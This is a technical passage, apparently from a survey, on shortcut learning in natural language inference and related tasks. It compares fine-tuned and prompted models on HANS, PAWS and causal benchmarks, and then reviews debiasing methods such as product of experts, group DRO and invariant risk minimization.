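Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 sixteen random examples from MNLI or QQP and compared it with fine-tuned models:

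| Test set | BERT-large, fine-tuned | RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | GPT-3, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.2% | 89.1% | 77.6% |
| HANS | 71.4% | 77.1% | 75.3% |
| QQP | 91.3% | 89.0% | 83.5% |
| PAWS | 40.1% | 39.5% | 73.7% |

GPT-3's accuracy is only 2.3 points lower on HANS than on MNLI, compared with 12.0 for RoBERTa, mainly because GPT-3 does badly on MNLI. It is also less accurate than RoBERTa on HANS. If accuracy is rescaled so that random guessing scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%, GPT-3 falls from 66% on MNLI to 51% on HANS, and RoBERTa from 84% to 54%. On this scale, GPT-3's drop is no longer negligible, though it is still about half the size of RoBERTa's.

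The improvement on PAWS is much larger, but it is hard to interpret without separate scores for each label. BERT's low score suggests that these are the 677 PAWS-QQP pairs. If so, a program that always answered "not a paraphrase" would be right about 72% of the time.

A third comparison avoids the problem of unequal starting points, because GPT-3 and a smaller RoBERTa were about equally accurate on the original question-answering examples (85.5% and 86.1%). When experts made small edits to those examples that changed the correct answer, GPT-3 scored 80.0% and RoBERTa 71.1%. This is better evidence that prompting a large model gives more robust answers than fine-tuning a small one, although the difference could come from the prompting, the model's size or both.

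The overlap rule still affected GPT-3. Si and colleagues found that when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch or a complete grammatical unit of the premise, GPT-3 was significantly less accurate on HANS pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer than on pairs where it gives the right one. They suspect that this preference for the rule comes from pre-training.

### What does "out of distribution" mean for a prompted model?

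The MNLI data used to fine-tune BERT is public. But most companies don't publish the enormous collections of text they use to train large language models, so outsiders can't check whether a test set comes from the same distribution.

The test set may even be in the training data. MNLI has been on the internet since 2017 and HANS and PAWS since 2019, and many developers also train their models on collections of older tasks rewritten as instructions. This kind of leak, called contamination, could completely hide a shortcut. Even without seeing the test pairs, BERT reached 100% on HANS after training on other pairs from the same templates. One way to avoid contamination is to write questions about events after the model's training data ends. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark that used recent news articles for this reason.

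The test examples can still differ from the examples in the prompt. Si and colleagues tested this in question answering by giving GPT-3 eight examples, either from the datasets used to train the fine-tuned models or from the new dataset being tested. GPT-3's F1 score on the new datasets was 77.2 in both cases, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 62.1. The examples evidently served to specify the task, and their source mattered little.

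Researchers can also compare a model's accuracy on examples where the shortcut gives the right answer with its accuracy on examples where it gives the wrong one. This comparison is meaningful for any model because it requires no knowledge of the training data. A large difference shows that something in pre-training, later training or the prompt biases the model towards the shortcut's answer.

### Shortcuts from the prompt

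The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes instinctive shortcuts, which a model brings to a prompt, from acquired shortcuts, which it picks up from the examples in the prompt.

GPT-4 took a shortcut when decoding a simple cipher in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded at least 50% of messages for each of the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) but less than 3% for any other shift. The method is the same for every shift, so its accuracy must have depended on how often it had seen each one. Similarly, a model may answer that Bill Gates is the founder of Microsoft when the text only mentions him visiting one of its buildings.

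To study acquired shortcuts, Si and colleagues changed the examples in GPT-3's prompt. In one task, the model had to decide which person a pronoun referred to. The people had occupations with strong gender stereotypes, and the correct answer fitted the stereotype in half of the test sentences. These are the results on the harder sentences, where grammar alone doesn't settle the answer:

| Sixteen examples in the prompt | Accuracy, answer fits stereotype | Accuracy, answer goes against it | Difference in points |
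|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 89.2% | 81.1% | 8.1 |
| All fit the stereotype | 93.4% | 42.4% | 51.0 |
| All go against it | 50.8% | 80.8% | −30.0 |

Sixteen examples were enough to create a strong shortcut or reverse it. Changing only the order of a balanced mix, so that all the examples that go against the stereotype came last, increased the difference from 8 points to 21.

A prompt can also push a model toward one kind of answer. In another test, only some of the questions could be answered from the text. When all eight examples in the prompt had the answer "cannot be determined" or something similar, GPT-3 got 99.9% of the unanswerable questions right but only 13.2% of the answerable ones. When the examples were eight unanswerable questions with stereotyped answers, it got 2.6% of the unanswerable questions right and 97.3% of the answerable ones. Adding an instruction not to rely on stereotypes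 raised accuracy on the unanswerable questions to 96.6% but lowered it on the answerable ones to 51.5%.

### How prompted models do on HANS

In *Shortcut Suite*, a collection of tests from 2024, the HANS results are broken down by rule and by whether the rule gives the right answer. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, used it on eight language models. They tried prompts with no examples, prompts with three random MNLI examples, and chain-of-thought prompts, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table gives accuracy on agreeing and then conflicting pairs, with the original BERT results for comparison:

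| Model and method | Words from the premise | Unbroken stretch | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 95 / 16 | 99 / 4 | 98 / 16 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 97 / 100 | 96 / 74 | 97 / 80 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 94 / 100 | 98 / 61 | 96 / 94 |
| Gemini-Pro, no examples | 81 / 98 | 89 / 49 | 78 / 47 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, no examples | 70 / 84 | 59 / 58 | 68 / 40 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, three examples | 93 / 39 | 91 / 23 | 97 / 9 |
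| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, no examples | 67 / 41 | 62 / 54 | 78 / 35 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, three examples | 100 / 4 | 100 / 3 | 100 / 2 |

GPT-4 no longer confuses subject and object, so it doesn't follow the simplest overlap rule. But when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, it still misjudges about a quarter of the pairs where the overlap suggests the wrong answer. For example, "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not imply "The lawyer danced".

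The result in the last row is as bad as any of BERT's. Meta's LLaMA2-Chat-70B scored 58% on a balanced sample of MNLI with the same kind of prompt. Answering "entailment" for every pair would have scored only 33%, so it was not simply giving that answer every time, and the high overlap in HANS must have triggered it. Three random examples could hardly have taught the model the overlap rule, and more likely brought out a preference it already had.

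In this family of models, the problem was worse in larger models. With three examples in the prompt, the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights got 75%, 49% and 4% of the conflicting pairs in the first group right. Song and colleagues report similar results from other studies and suggest that larger models learn more from the examples they see, including any shortcuts. But the 7-billion version is a weak comparison because it scored only 40% on MNLI and may not have been following any consistent rule.

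Chain of thought helps in many cases, but the written reasoning can contain the same mistake as the answer. Given a sentence in which a manager near a professor recommended some bankers, Gemini-Pro wrote that, according to the premise, the professor had recommended them, and it concluded "entailment". With chain of thought, GPT-4's accuracy on conflicting pairs rose from 80% to 94% when the hypothesis was a grammatical unit of the premise, but fell from 74% to 61% when it was an unbroken stretch of the premise's words.

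The researchers also added irrelevant true statements such as "and green is not red" to the end of MNLI hypotheses. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, and it answered "contradiction" more often, as a model that relies on negation words would. Part of the drop probably comes from the strangeness of the added text, because accuracy also fell, to 67.4%, when they repeated phrases without a negation, such as "red is red", five times in the premise or hypothesis.

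On paraphrase detection, GPT-4's score fell from 73.7% on QQP to 64.2% on PAWS, and Gemini-Pro's fell from 75.9% to 47.4%. When asked for their confidence as a percentage, the models rarely gave a figure below 60%, and their stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by more on the shortcut tests than on ordinary MNLI data.

Min and colleagues later tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Without examples, it scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. Its HANS score was higher than the 76% scored by McCoy and colleagues' crowd workers, but well below the linguists' 97%. It was also below the average of about 90% for GPT-4 in the table above, although GPT-4o is newer. The GPT-4 and GPT-4o tests were run by different teams with different prompts, which may explain the difference.

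A change in the prompt can also raise a HANS score for the wrong reason. Min and colleagues added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, showing who does what to whom. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 87% on HANS but fell to 75% on MNLI. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences, so the model answered "not entailment" more often, which is the right answer for half of HANS.

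A limited search in October 2026 found no HANS score for a model released that year. GPT-4o, which scored 82%, is from an older generation, and the strongest current models may do considerably better.

### Do newer models depend on familiar words?

Yu and Zhou tested more recent models on causal reasoning rather than NLI, removing familiar words from benchmark questions. In CLadder, for example, a question may give the probability that an alarm rings for people who drink coffee and for people who don't, and the model has to output whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely. These probabilities are enough to determine the answer, but if the question is about smoking and cancer, a model could ignore them and rely on the link between the two in its training data.

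Their method, Caliper, replaces the names of the variables in CLadder with symbols such as X1 and X2 and leaves the numbers alone. Two other benchmarks don't list their variables, so there the program replaces every noun. CRASS has four-choice questions about what would have happened if something had been different, and e-CARE has questions about everyday causes and effects. Here are the average accuracies of nine large models from 2024 to 2026, including versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3:

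| Benchmark | Original wording | Symbols | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, effects of an action | 64.2% | 57.5% | 6.7 |
| CRASS | 91.6% | 62.0% | 29.6 |
| e-CARE | 81.1% | 63.0% | 18.0 |

(Yu and Zhou computed the losses before rounding.)

They conclude that the models show little sign of causal reasoning once the familiar words are gone. This conclusion is too strong for CRASS and e-CARE, because the answers depend on what the nouns mean. For example, a question might ask what would have happened if a glass had landed on a cushion instead of a stone floor. When symbols replace the nouns, the question says that X1 landed on X2 instead of X3, and a reader can't tell whether anything would have broken. Even a perfect reasoner would lose accuracy, so the 29.6-point drop doesn't measure shortcut use.

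CLadder is a fairer test, since the rewritten questions should still contain everything needed to answer them. Models might still do worse simply because the symbols are unfamiliar. Yu and Zhou ran two controls for this on five smaller models with 3.8 to 14 billion weights. The symbols caused no loss of accuracy on CLadder questions about observed frequencies, and almost none on questions that already used made-up words for variables. But accuracy before the change was about 51% on the first group and also near chance on the second, where chance is 50% for yes-or-no questions. Accuracy had little room to fall, so these controls can't rule out an effect of unfamiliar symbols.

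The results by topic are better evidence. The smaller models lost 21 points on questions about vaccines and 12 on questions about smoking, but gained 9 on questions about water. If unfamiliar symbols were the only problem, the loss should be about the same for every topic. The pattern fits the idea that models partly answer from what they have read about well-known causes.

However, some of the loss on CLadder comes from faulty rewriting. In one of Yu and Zhou's three printed examples, "freckles" becomes X3 in the facts, but the question is about X2. In another, the facts still mention people who "drink coffee", while "drinking" in the question has become X2. Yu and Zhou chose these examples because the model's confidence fell so much, so the examples may be worse than most.

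The models also had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length first, lost 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE. These losses are smaller than the averages in the table, but about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. When Qwen2.5-14B received five solved examples with ordinary names, it answered 72.2% of the CLadder questions with symbols correctly, compared with 64.0% of the original questions without examples, so for that model, at least, the low score with symbols did not reflect a lack of ability.

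Word overlap also affects how newer models represent sentences internally. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) used groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase in different words, and a sentence with nearly the same words but another meaning. They turned each sentence into a vector at every layer and counted how often the original and the paraphrase were the closest pair. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 often placed the two sentences that shared words closer together, and training to follow instructions reduced this only in the later layers. Models built to compare meanings did almost perfectly when only a name had changed, but struggled when the change was to who did what to whom.

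These errors matter for search engines and other programs that compare sentence vectors. The same models might still answer NLI questions correctly, because when answering they can use far more information than one vector per sentence contains.

Word overlap may also raise scores on tests of figurative language. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, found that accuracy on NLI pairs with metaphors depended more on word overlap and sentence length than on whether a metaphor was present. In several of their datasets, people had made the hypothesis by replacing one or two words of the premise. Fully rewriting the metaphorical sentences as literal ones lowered Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy by about 7 points on two of these datasets, but by only 2 points on a dataset of naturally written sentences. The evidence is correlational, and some rewritten sentences may have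 changed in meaning because a language model wrote them.

### What happens when researchers fine-tune a newer model?

A model that does well when prompted may still learn a shortcut from a flawed dataset. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models from 2024 on a small part of MNLI. Both have more than 60 times as many weights as BERT-base.

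| Model | MNLI, familiar genres | HANS, agreeing | HANS, conflicting | HANS, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% | 69.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% | 72.2% |

Both models did far worse on the conflicting pairs than random guessing among the three labels, which would get 67% right, so they were strongly biased towards answering "entailment". They did better on these pairs than BERT-base, which got 12% right in the original HANS experiment. But they did worse overall than RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model from 2019, which scored between 77% and 82% in the experiments above after training on MNLI.

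The amount of training data may explain this. Only about one in 1,500 MNLI pairs contradicts the overlap rule, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about seven such pairs. Tu and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on HANS depends on these examples, and a newer model trained on a small sample has very few to learn from.

This experiment doesn't prove that fine-tuning created the shortcut, because Gao and colleagues compare only fine-tuned models on HANS. Llama 3.1 may have tended to label sentence pairs with overlapping words "entailment" even before fine-tuning, as the earlier LLaMA2 seems to have done. A better test would evaluate the same model on the same HANS pairs before and after fine-tuning.

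In their other experiments, the researchers deliberately put the shortcut into the training data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose between five diagnoses for invented patients. Some descriptions included an early suggestion of a diagnosis, which was correct in 70% of those training cases but added no medical evidence. The fine-tuned model diagnosed 65.8% of new patients correctly when there was no suggestion. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion to the same cases, its accuracy fell to 37.0%.

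In the simplest experiment, the model was trained on 200 sums in which the answer was always both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2, so nothing in the data favoured the intended rule. On new sums where the two rules gave different answers, the model followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%. When training data fit two rules equally well, they don't determine which one a model follows, even if it has 8 billion weights. The same was true of the hundred BERT runs on MNLI.

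## What narrows the gap, and at what cost?

Debiasing recovers part of the accuracy that BERT loses on challenge sets, usually at the cost of some accuracy on ordinary test data. In experiments from 2026 it raised BERT-base's accuracy on HANS from about 52% to 64%. RoBERTa scored 74% there with no debiasing at all. The methods differ mainly in what researchers have to know before training starts:

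| Needed in advance | Methods |
|---|---|
| The shortcut | Product of experts, edited or balanced training data, edits at test time |
| The group that each training example belongs to | Group DRO, retraining the last layer |
| Several sources in which the shortcut varies in strength | Invariant risk minimization |
| Nothing about the shortcut | Weak bias models, reweighting of errors, generative classifiers |

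### Product of experts

In a *product of experts*, a simple model already accounts for the shortcut, so the main model gains little by learning it. Researchers first train a bias-only model that receives just the suspected cue, such as the number of shared words. It outputs a probability b for each label, and its weights stay fixed from then on. They then train the main model, whose probabilities are p. For each example, the program multiplies the two probabilities of each label and rescales the results to add up to 1, which is the same as computing

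combined probability = softmax(log p + log b)

The training error is calculated from the combined probability, but only the main model's weights are updated. At test time the bias-only model is removed, and the main model's probability p alone determines the answer. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) used such combinations to counter several known shortcuts. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) describes the same method as fitting whatever the biased model leaves unexplained.

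In ordinary training, each update raises the correct label's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. A product of experts replaces p with the experts' combined probability for that label.

Suppose there are two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and a bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 0.89 whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, which is about how often that rule is right in MNLI. The main model has started to learn the same rule and gives entailment 0.70. For a training pair with the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.70 × 0.89 = 0.623 for entailment and 0.30 × 0.11 = 0.033 for non-entailment. The combined probability of entailment, the correct label, is therefore 0.623 / (0.623 + 0.033) = 0.95. If the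 premise is "The actor was paid by the judge" instead, both models give the same probabilities as before, but the correct label is now non-entailment, which has a combined probability of only 0.05.

| Pair | Main model's probability for the correct label | Combined probability | Push, ordinary training | Push, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Conflicting | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

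Agreeing pairs push the model towards entailment and conflicting pairs push it away. In ordinary training, the agreeing pairs outweigh the conflicting ones because there are so many of them (0.89 × 0.30 − 0.11 × 0.70 = 0.19), so the model leans further towards the rule. With the product of experts, the sum is 0.89 × 0.05 − 0.11 × 0.95 = −0.06, and training pushes the main model back. The pushes cancel when the main model gives each label a probability of 0.50, so overlap alone no longer moves it either way. Learning who paid whom still lowers the error, because that separates the two pairs.

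This works only if the bias-only model has the right confidence. If it gave entailment a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.89, the pushes would cancel only when the main model gave entailment about 8% on overlapping pairs, so the main model would have learned the opposite shortcut. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* includes a version in which the main model also learns a multiplier g for each example and uses g × log b in place of log b. The main model could remove the bias-only model's effect by setting g to zero, so this version adds a penalty when the scaled probabilities are close to uniform.

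### How far it gets on HANS

The choice of bias-only model matters a lot. He reports results for BERT trained on MNLI with three of them:

| Input to the bias-only model | MNLI accuracy | F1 on HANS non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 84.5% | 36.4 |
| The hypothesis | 84.3% | 48.1 |
| The words, without their order | 82.1% | 48.3 |
| Hand-made overlap features | 81.7% | 57.7 |

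The features designed for the overlap shortcut produce the largest gain on HANS and the largest loss on MNLI. The hypothesis-only model can't detect overlap, but using it still raises F1 on HANS by nearly 12 points, perhaps only because it makes BERT less likely to predict "entailment".

Ravuru and Srivastava instead used the patterns that their program had found BERT relying on, so nobody had to list them by hand. BERT-base's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 63.8%, and its accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.6% to 83.7%. A variant that also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label reached 65.0% on HANS. The scores on the conflicting pairs vary widely (each is the mean and standard deviation over three runs):

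| Conflicting HANS pairs | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Words from the premise | 9.5% ± 9.8 | 54.3% ± 18.9 |
| Unbroken stretch | 1.4% ± 1.2 | 15.3% ± 2.7 |
| Grammatical unit | 5.3% ± 0.9 | 29.0% ± 1.9 |

Most of the improvement is on the first group, where it is also least predictable. A team that trained one model this way might get 35% or 73% on those pairs and could not tell which from its MNLI score. On the other two groups, the debiased BERT still follows the overlap rule most of the time.

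Earlier debiasing methods brought BERT-base to at most about 70% accuracy on HANS. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports a similar figure, 69.8%, for a product of experts that used features designed by hand for HANS, but its accuracy on the worst of the six groups of HANS pairs was 38.7%. The automatic patterns therefore score about six points lower than the hand-designed features.

The starting point of 52.4% is also low. Tu and colleagues got 62.5% from BERT-base with no debiasing, just by training for up to 20 epochs. Ravuru and Srivastava trained their standard model for five epochs in batches of 1,024 examples, or about 1,900 weight updates. Batches of 32 would have given about 61,000. Part of the 11-point gain may therefore be making up for a short training run.

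### Changing the data instead of the training

If people know which cue misleads the model, they can also edit it out of the data. In counterfactual augmentation, annotators change an example just enough to change its label, and the model trains on both versions. The hope is that the part they changed is what determines the label.

A toy example from He shows how training on edited examples can go wrong. The original data are "The book is good" (positive) and "The movie is boring" (negative). The edited versions are "The book is not good" (negative) and "The movie is fascinating" (positive). A simple classifier that gives each word a weight learns from these four sentences to ignore "book" and "movie", as it should. But it also learns to ignore "good", because the edit left that word in place and it therefore occurs once with each label.

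Edits can even strengthen a shortcut. When crowd workers edited NLI pairs, the share of contradictions among hypotheses with a negation word rose from 52% to 66%, and the share of entailments among pairs with more than 90% word overlap rose from 66% to 77%. People still use "not" to create a contradiction, whether they are writing a sentence or editing one. In He's experiments, a wider variety of edits made models more accurate on new data, but adding more edited pairs soon stopped helping.

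Researchers can also filter the data. Du and colleagues describe adversarial filtering, which drops the examples that a committee of strong models classifies easily, but they warn that refining a dataset removes only a limited number of recognised biases. A more direct method is to balance the data by dropping examples until the cue no longer predicts the label. For RoBERTa-large, He reports a test of this method on two cues, word overlap and a pair of exclamation marks added to neutral examples. Balancing was enough for the exclamation marks, but a model trained on balanced high-overlap pairs still did worse on pairs with low overlap. Unlike the exclamation marks, overlap bears on the correct label, and a model trained only on high-overlap pairs hasn't been trained to recognise an entailment in different words.

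Erasing a cue from a model's internal vectors can also reduce accuracy. In He's tests, removing information about overlap lowered NLI accuracy, while removing information about exclamation marks did not. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied an erasure method called LEACE to BERT, its MNLI accuracy fell by about 15 points.

People who use large language models often cannot access the training data or model weights. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes editing the input at test time. A second language model rewrites the text once for each possible value of the shortcut, and the final prediction is a weighted average of the predictions on all versions.

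Suppose a model estimates the probability that a biography describes a surgeon, and the content apart from gender supports a probability of 0.60, or odds of 1.5. In the training data, 75% of the surgeons and 25% of the others are men. If the model learned this association exactly, it multiplies the odds by 3 for a man and divides them by 3 for a woman, which gives probabilities of 0.82 and 0.33. Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of the biography gives 0.58, which is slightly below 0.60 but no longer depends on the gender in the original text. Matton and colleagues prove that averaging with fixed weights, as here, always ranks texts in the same order as the best possible predictor that ignores the shortcut.

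The proof assumes that an editor can change the shortcut without changing anything relevant to the label. An editor can plausibly do this for pronouns in a biography, but not for "not" in a hypothesis. The method also requires a separate rewrite and prediction for each value of the shortcut. In tests with six language models on two classification benchmarks, the method often came close to the accuracy of models fine-tuned on balanced data.

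### When each example has a group label

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) requires each training example to be labeled with a group, such as "contradiction with a negation word" or "contradiction without one". Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, while group DRO minimizes the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest. If 90% of the examples agree with the shortcut and have a loss of 0.1, and the other 10% conflict with it and have a loss of 2.0, the overall average is only 0.29. Group DRO would focus on reducing the loss of the 10%.

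Ravuru and Srivastava tested SCER, a newer method related to group DRO that also penalises errors in the worst group. They split MNLI's development set by label and by whether a negation word was present. BERT was least accurate on neutral pairs with negation, and SCER raised accuracy there from 62.1% to 73.9%. That group has only 87 pairs, so a single pair changes its accuracy by more than a percentage point. Accuracy also rose to 59.6% on HANS, which tests an overlap cue that the SCER groups did not target.

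A method that takes less compute keeps the trained model and retrains only its last layer, on data with equal numbers of examples from each group. This should help if the model already computes the right information but weights it badly, which seems to be true for online comments. On the CivilComments dataset, retraining BERT's last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Ravuru and Srivastava formed the groups from automatically discovered patterns, and did about as well as earlier researchers who used hand-labelled groups and got 70.1%.

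The same method failed on MNLI, where it lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.4 points, did not improve its HANS score, and reduced accuracy on the worst negation group to 37.9%. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the relevant patterns are spread over all three labels in a way that one layer can't reweight. Another possible reason is that the distinction between subject and object is lost before the final layer, since Brown and colleagues found that good and poor BERT runs differ mainly in their last few layers.

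Worst-group accuracy can hide a tradeoff between two kinds of harm. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a product of experts on CivilComments. Worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with their own patterns, several of which detect mentions of demographic groups, and 69.3% with a plain list of insults. For each of the eight demographic groups, their patterns made the model more accurate than the insult list did on harmless comments about the group, but less accurate on toxic ones. A site that used their patterns would delete fewer harmless comments about these groups but leave more abuse online.

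### When the shortcut varies between sources

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs training data from several environments, such as websites or time periods, but no description of the shortcut. It looks for a model whose predictions are right for every environment. If a cue agrees with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, a model that relies on it should be 70% confident in the first and 90% in the second, so no single confidence level is right for both. A feature that is equally reliable in both environments doesn't cause this conflict.

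The practical version of IRM minimizes

Σ over environments [ loss + λ × (slope)² ]

The slope is how fast the loss in that environment changes when all the model's scores are multiplied by a number just above 1. It is zero when the model's confidence is right for that environment. λ sets the penalty's weight.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested when this works on text. They planted three kinds of shortcut in each of three datasets, varied the shortcuts' strength between two training environments, and reversed them in the test data. IRM beat ordinary training on the reversed data in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on in-distribution data. In one combination, the task was to predict whether Amazon customers would find a book review helpful, and the shortcut was inserted words that correlated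 with the label. Ordinary training scored 11.7% on the reversed data and IRM scored 67.2%. On in-distribution data, ordinary training scored 81.4% and IRM scored 75.8%.

Another test used a naturally occurring shortcut, the association between gender and profession in online biographies. The association held for 99% of the biographies in one training environment and 80% in the other, and was fully reversed in the test data. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies have much in common, it rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance.

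Words that already carry meaning are harder to deal with. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into favourable film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into unfavourable ones. A strong penalty raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.1% on reviews where the name suggested the wrong label. However, accuracy on reviews without an inserted name fell from 75.9% to 71.6%, and the model with the strong penalty did worse than the ordinary one on the full mixed test set.

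These experiments trained only a final layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT, so IRM may behave differently when all the weights can change. IRM also needs environments in which the shortcut differs in strength. If the shortcut is equally strong in both, IRM reduces to ordinary training. Grunenwald and colleagues describe an earlier study that found little benefit from using MNLI's genres as environments, while environments built to differ in a known bias worked better. MNLI's workers got the same writing task for every genre, so the cues they left are probably about equally strong in all of them.

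### When nobody knows the shortcut

A product of experts does not need a list of known shortcuts if a weak model can learn them from the data. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) trains a weak model on the full task in the usual way, freezes it, and uses it as the bias-only model. The weak model is expected to learn mostly the easy cues. If it also learns part of the real task, the main model gets less training signal for that part.

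*Peel, Don't Whack* trains a model against automatic adversaries, which don't require anyone to specify word overlap as a shortcut. The first adversary lowered accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 56.6%, presumably because the model dropped one shortcut and relied more on another. With six adversaries, accuracy rose to 62.3%. But a single adversary with the same total amount of training also reached 62.3%, so the gain may not come from the variety of adversaries. Both results are 7.5 points below the version that used hand-made overlap features.

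Another approach is to give more weight to examples that an ordinary model gets wrong. In Just Train Twice (JTT), researchers train a model, find its errors on the training data, and train a second model with those examples repeated. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, JTT raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 5.8 points but lowered its accuracy on SNLI, a dataset it had not trained on, from 80.1% to 75.4%. JTT lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS by 2.0 points. Some training examples are probably hard because their labels are wrong, and JTT repeats those too.

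Reweighting can also be confused with a product of experts, but the two differ on examples where the biased model is confidently wrong. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, gives an example less weight the more confident a hypothesis-only model is, whether or not its prediction is correct. If that model assigns a high probability to contradiction for "Nobody is sleeping" but the correct label is entailment, the example gets a low weight. In a true product of experts, it would produce one of the largest gradients in the dataset. Mathew reports 89.1% accuracy on SNLI, compared with 89.3% for ordinary training, but doesn't report accuracy on a challenge set such as HANS, so the small drop is little evidence of whether the method is worthwhile.

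In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained a classifier to predict the text from the label, word by word, instead of the label from the text. An ordinary classifier can stop learning once it finds a cue that predicts the label, but a generative classifier has to model everything in the text. They trained a small language model on texts that each began with a marker for the label. To classify a new text, they ran the model once with each marker and chose the label that made the text most probable, adjusting for how common each label is.

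On CivilComments, the generative model had a worst-group accuracy of 61.4%, compared with 53.3% for an ordinary classifier, but its average accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.6%. On three of four image benchmarks the generative models improved on both measures, so the drop in average accuracy may be specific to this text dataset or model. Li and colleagues trained all their models from scratch, without the pre-training that gives BERT much of its ability.

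### Do the gains hold up elsewhere?

Some published gains depend on tuning a method with labelled data from the datasets used to test it. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) trained NLI models on SNLI while discouraging them from predicting the label from the hypothesis alone. One of their two methods beat the baseline on 9 of 12 other datasets. However, they chose the best of 36 combinations of settings separately for each dataset, using labelled examples from that dataset. Eight of the nine gains were no more than 2 points. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points on the hard part of SNLI, which has fewer hypothesis cues, so the method should have helped there.

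Their second method raised accuracy on one target dataset by 17 points, but the settings that achieved this lowered accuracy on SNLI by almost 50 points. Choosing those settings would require labeled examples from the target, and anyone with enough of those could train on them instead.

Li and colleagues chose their settings using only in-distribution data, since nobody knows in advance which shift will occur. With these settings, Learning from Failure, which uses a deliberately biased model to find hard examples, did worse than ordinary training on four of five shifted test sets, and JTT did worse on two.

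A gain on one challenge set may also not carry over to other data. Training with a product of experts raised BERT's HANS score by 11 points but barely changed its accuracy on SNLI (80.1% before, 80.2% after). The model trained this way scored between 23% and 30% on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, where people wrote hypotheses to fool models. That is below the 33% expected from random guessing.

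HANS may exaggerate the problem that debiasing is meant to solve. On HANS, BERT-base got 99.2% of the entailments and 12.9% of the non-entailments right. On high-overlap pairs that people wrote for MNLI, it got 96.4% and 82.5% right. The gap left for debiasing to close was about 14 points on the MNLI pairs, compared with 86 on HANS.

The loss on ordinary data is small for a product of experts, but it applies to many more inputs. In Ravuru and Srivastava's runs, average accuracy over the three conflicting HANS groups rose by 27.5 points and MNLI accuracy fell by 0.9. If a share x of a product's inputs resemble the conflicting pairs, debiasing raises overall accuracy only when

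27.5x > 0.9 × (1 − x)

which means that x has to be above about 3%. In MNLI's training data it is below 0.07%. For an ordinary mix of inputs, debiasing against word overlap would slightly lower the average, so it pays only where mistakes on the conflicting inputs are especially costly.

Debiasing also leaves the shortcut in the model. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) tested debiased models with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property, such as word overlap, from a model's internal vectors. The harder the training had pushed a model away from a bias, the more easily a probe could extract that bias from its vectors.

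A model that improves on HANS can still encode word overlap, because it has to detect overlap to treat overlapping pairs with more care. Erasing this information does damage, which also suggests that a good NLI model needs it. A better HANS score is therefore not evidence that the model has lost the cue, and further fine-tuning on biased data could plausibly bring the shortcut back.

Weaker reliance on a cue does not guarantee a better score either. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated their editing test on debiased models. Retraining BERT's last layer reduced the average effect of removing a pattern by 62%, and a product of experts reduced it by 52%, but only the product of experts improved accuracy on HANS.

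### Debiasing or a better pre-trained model?

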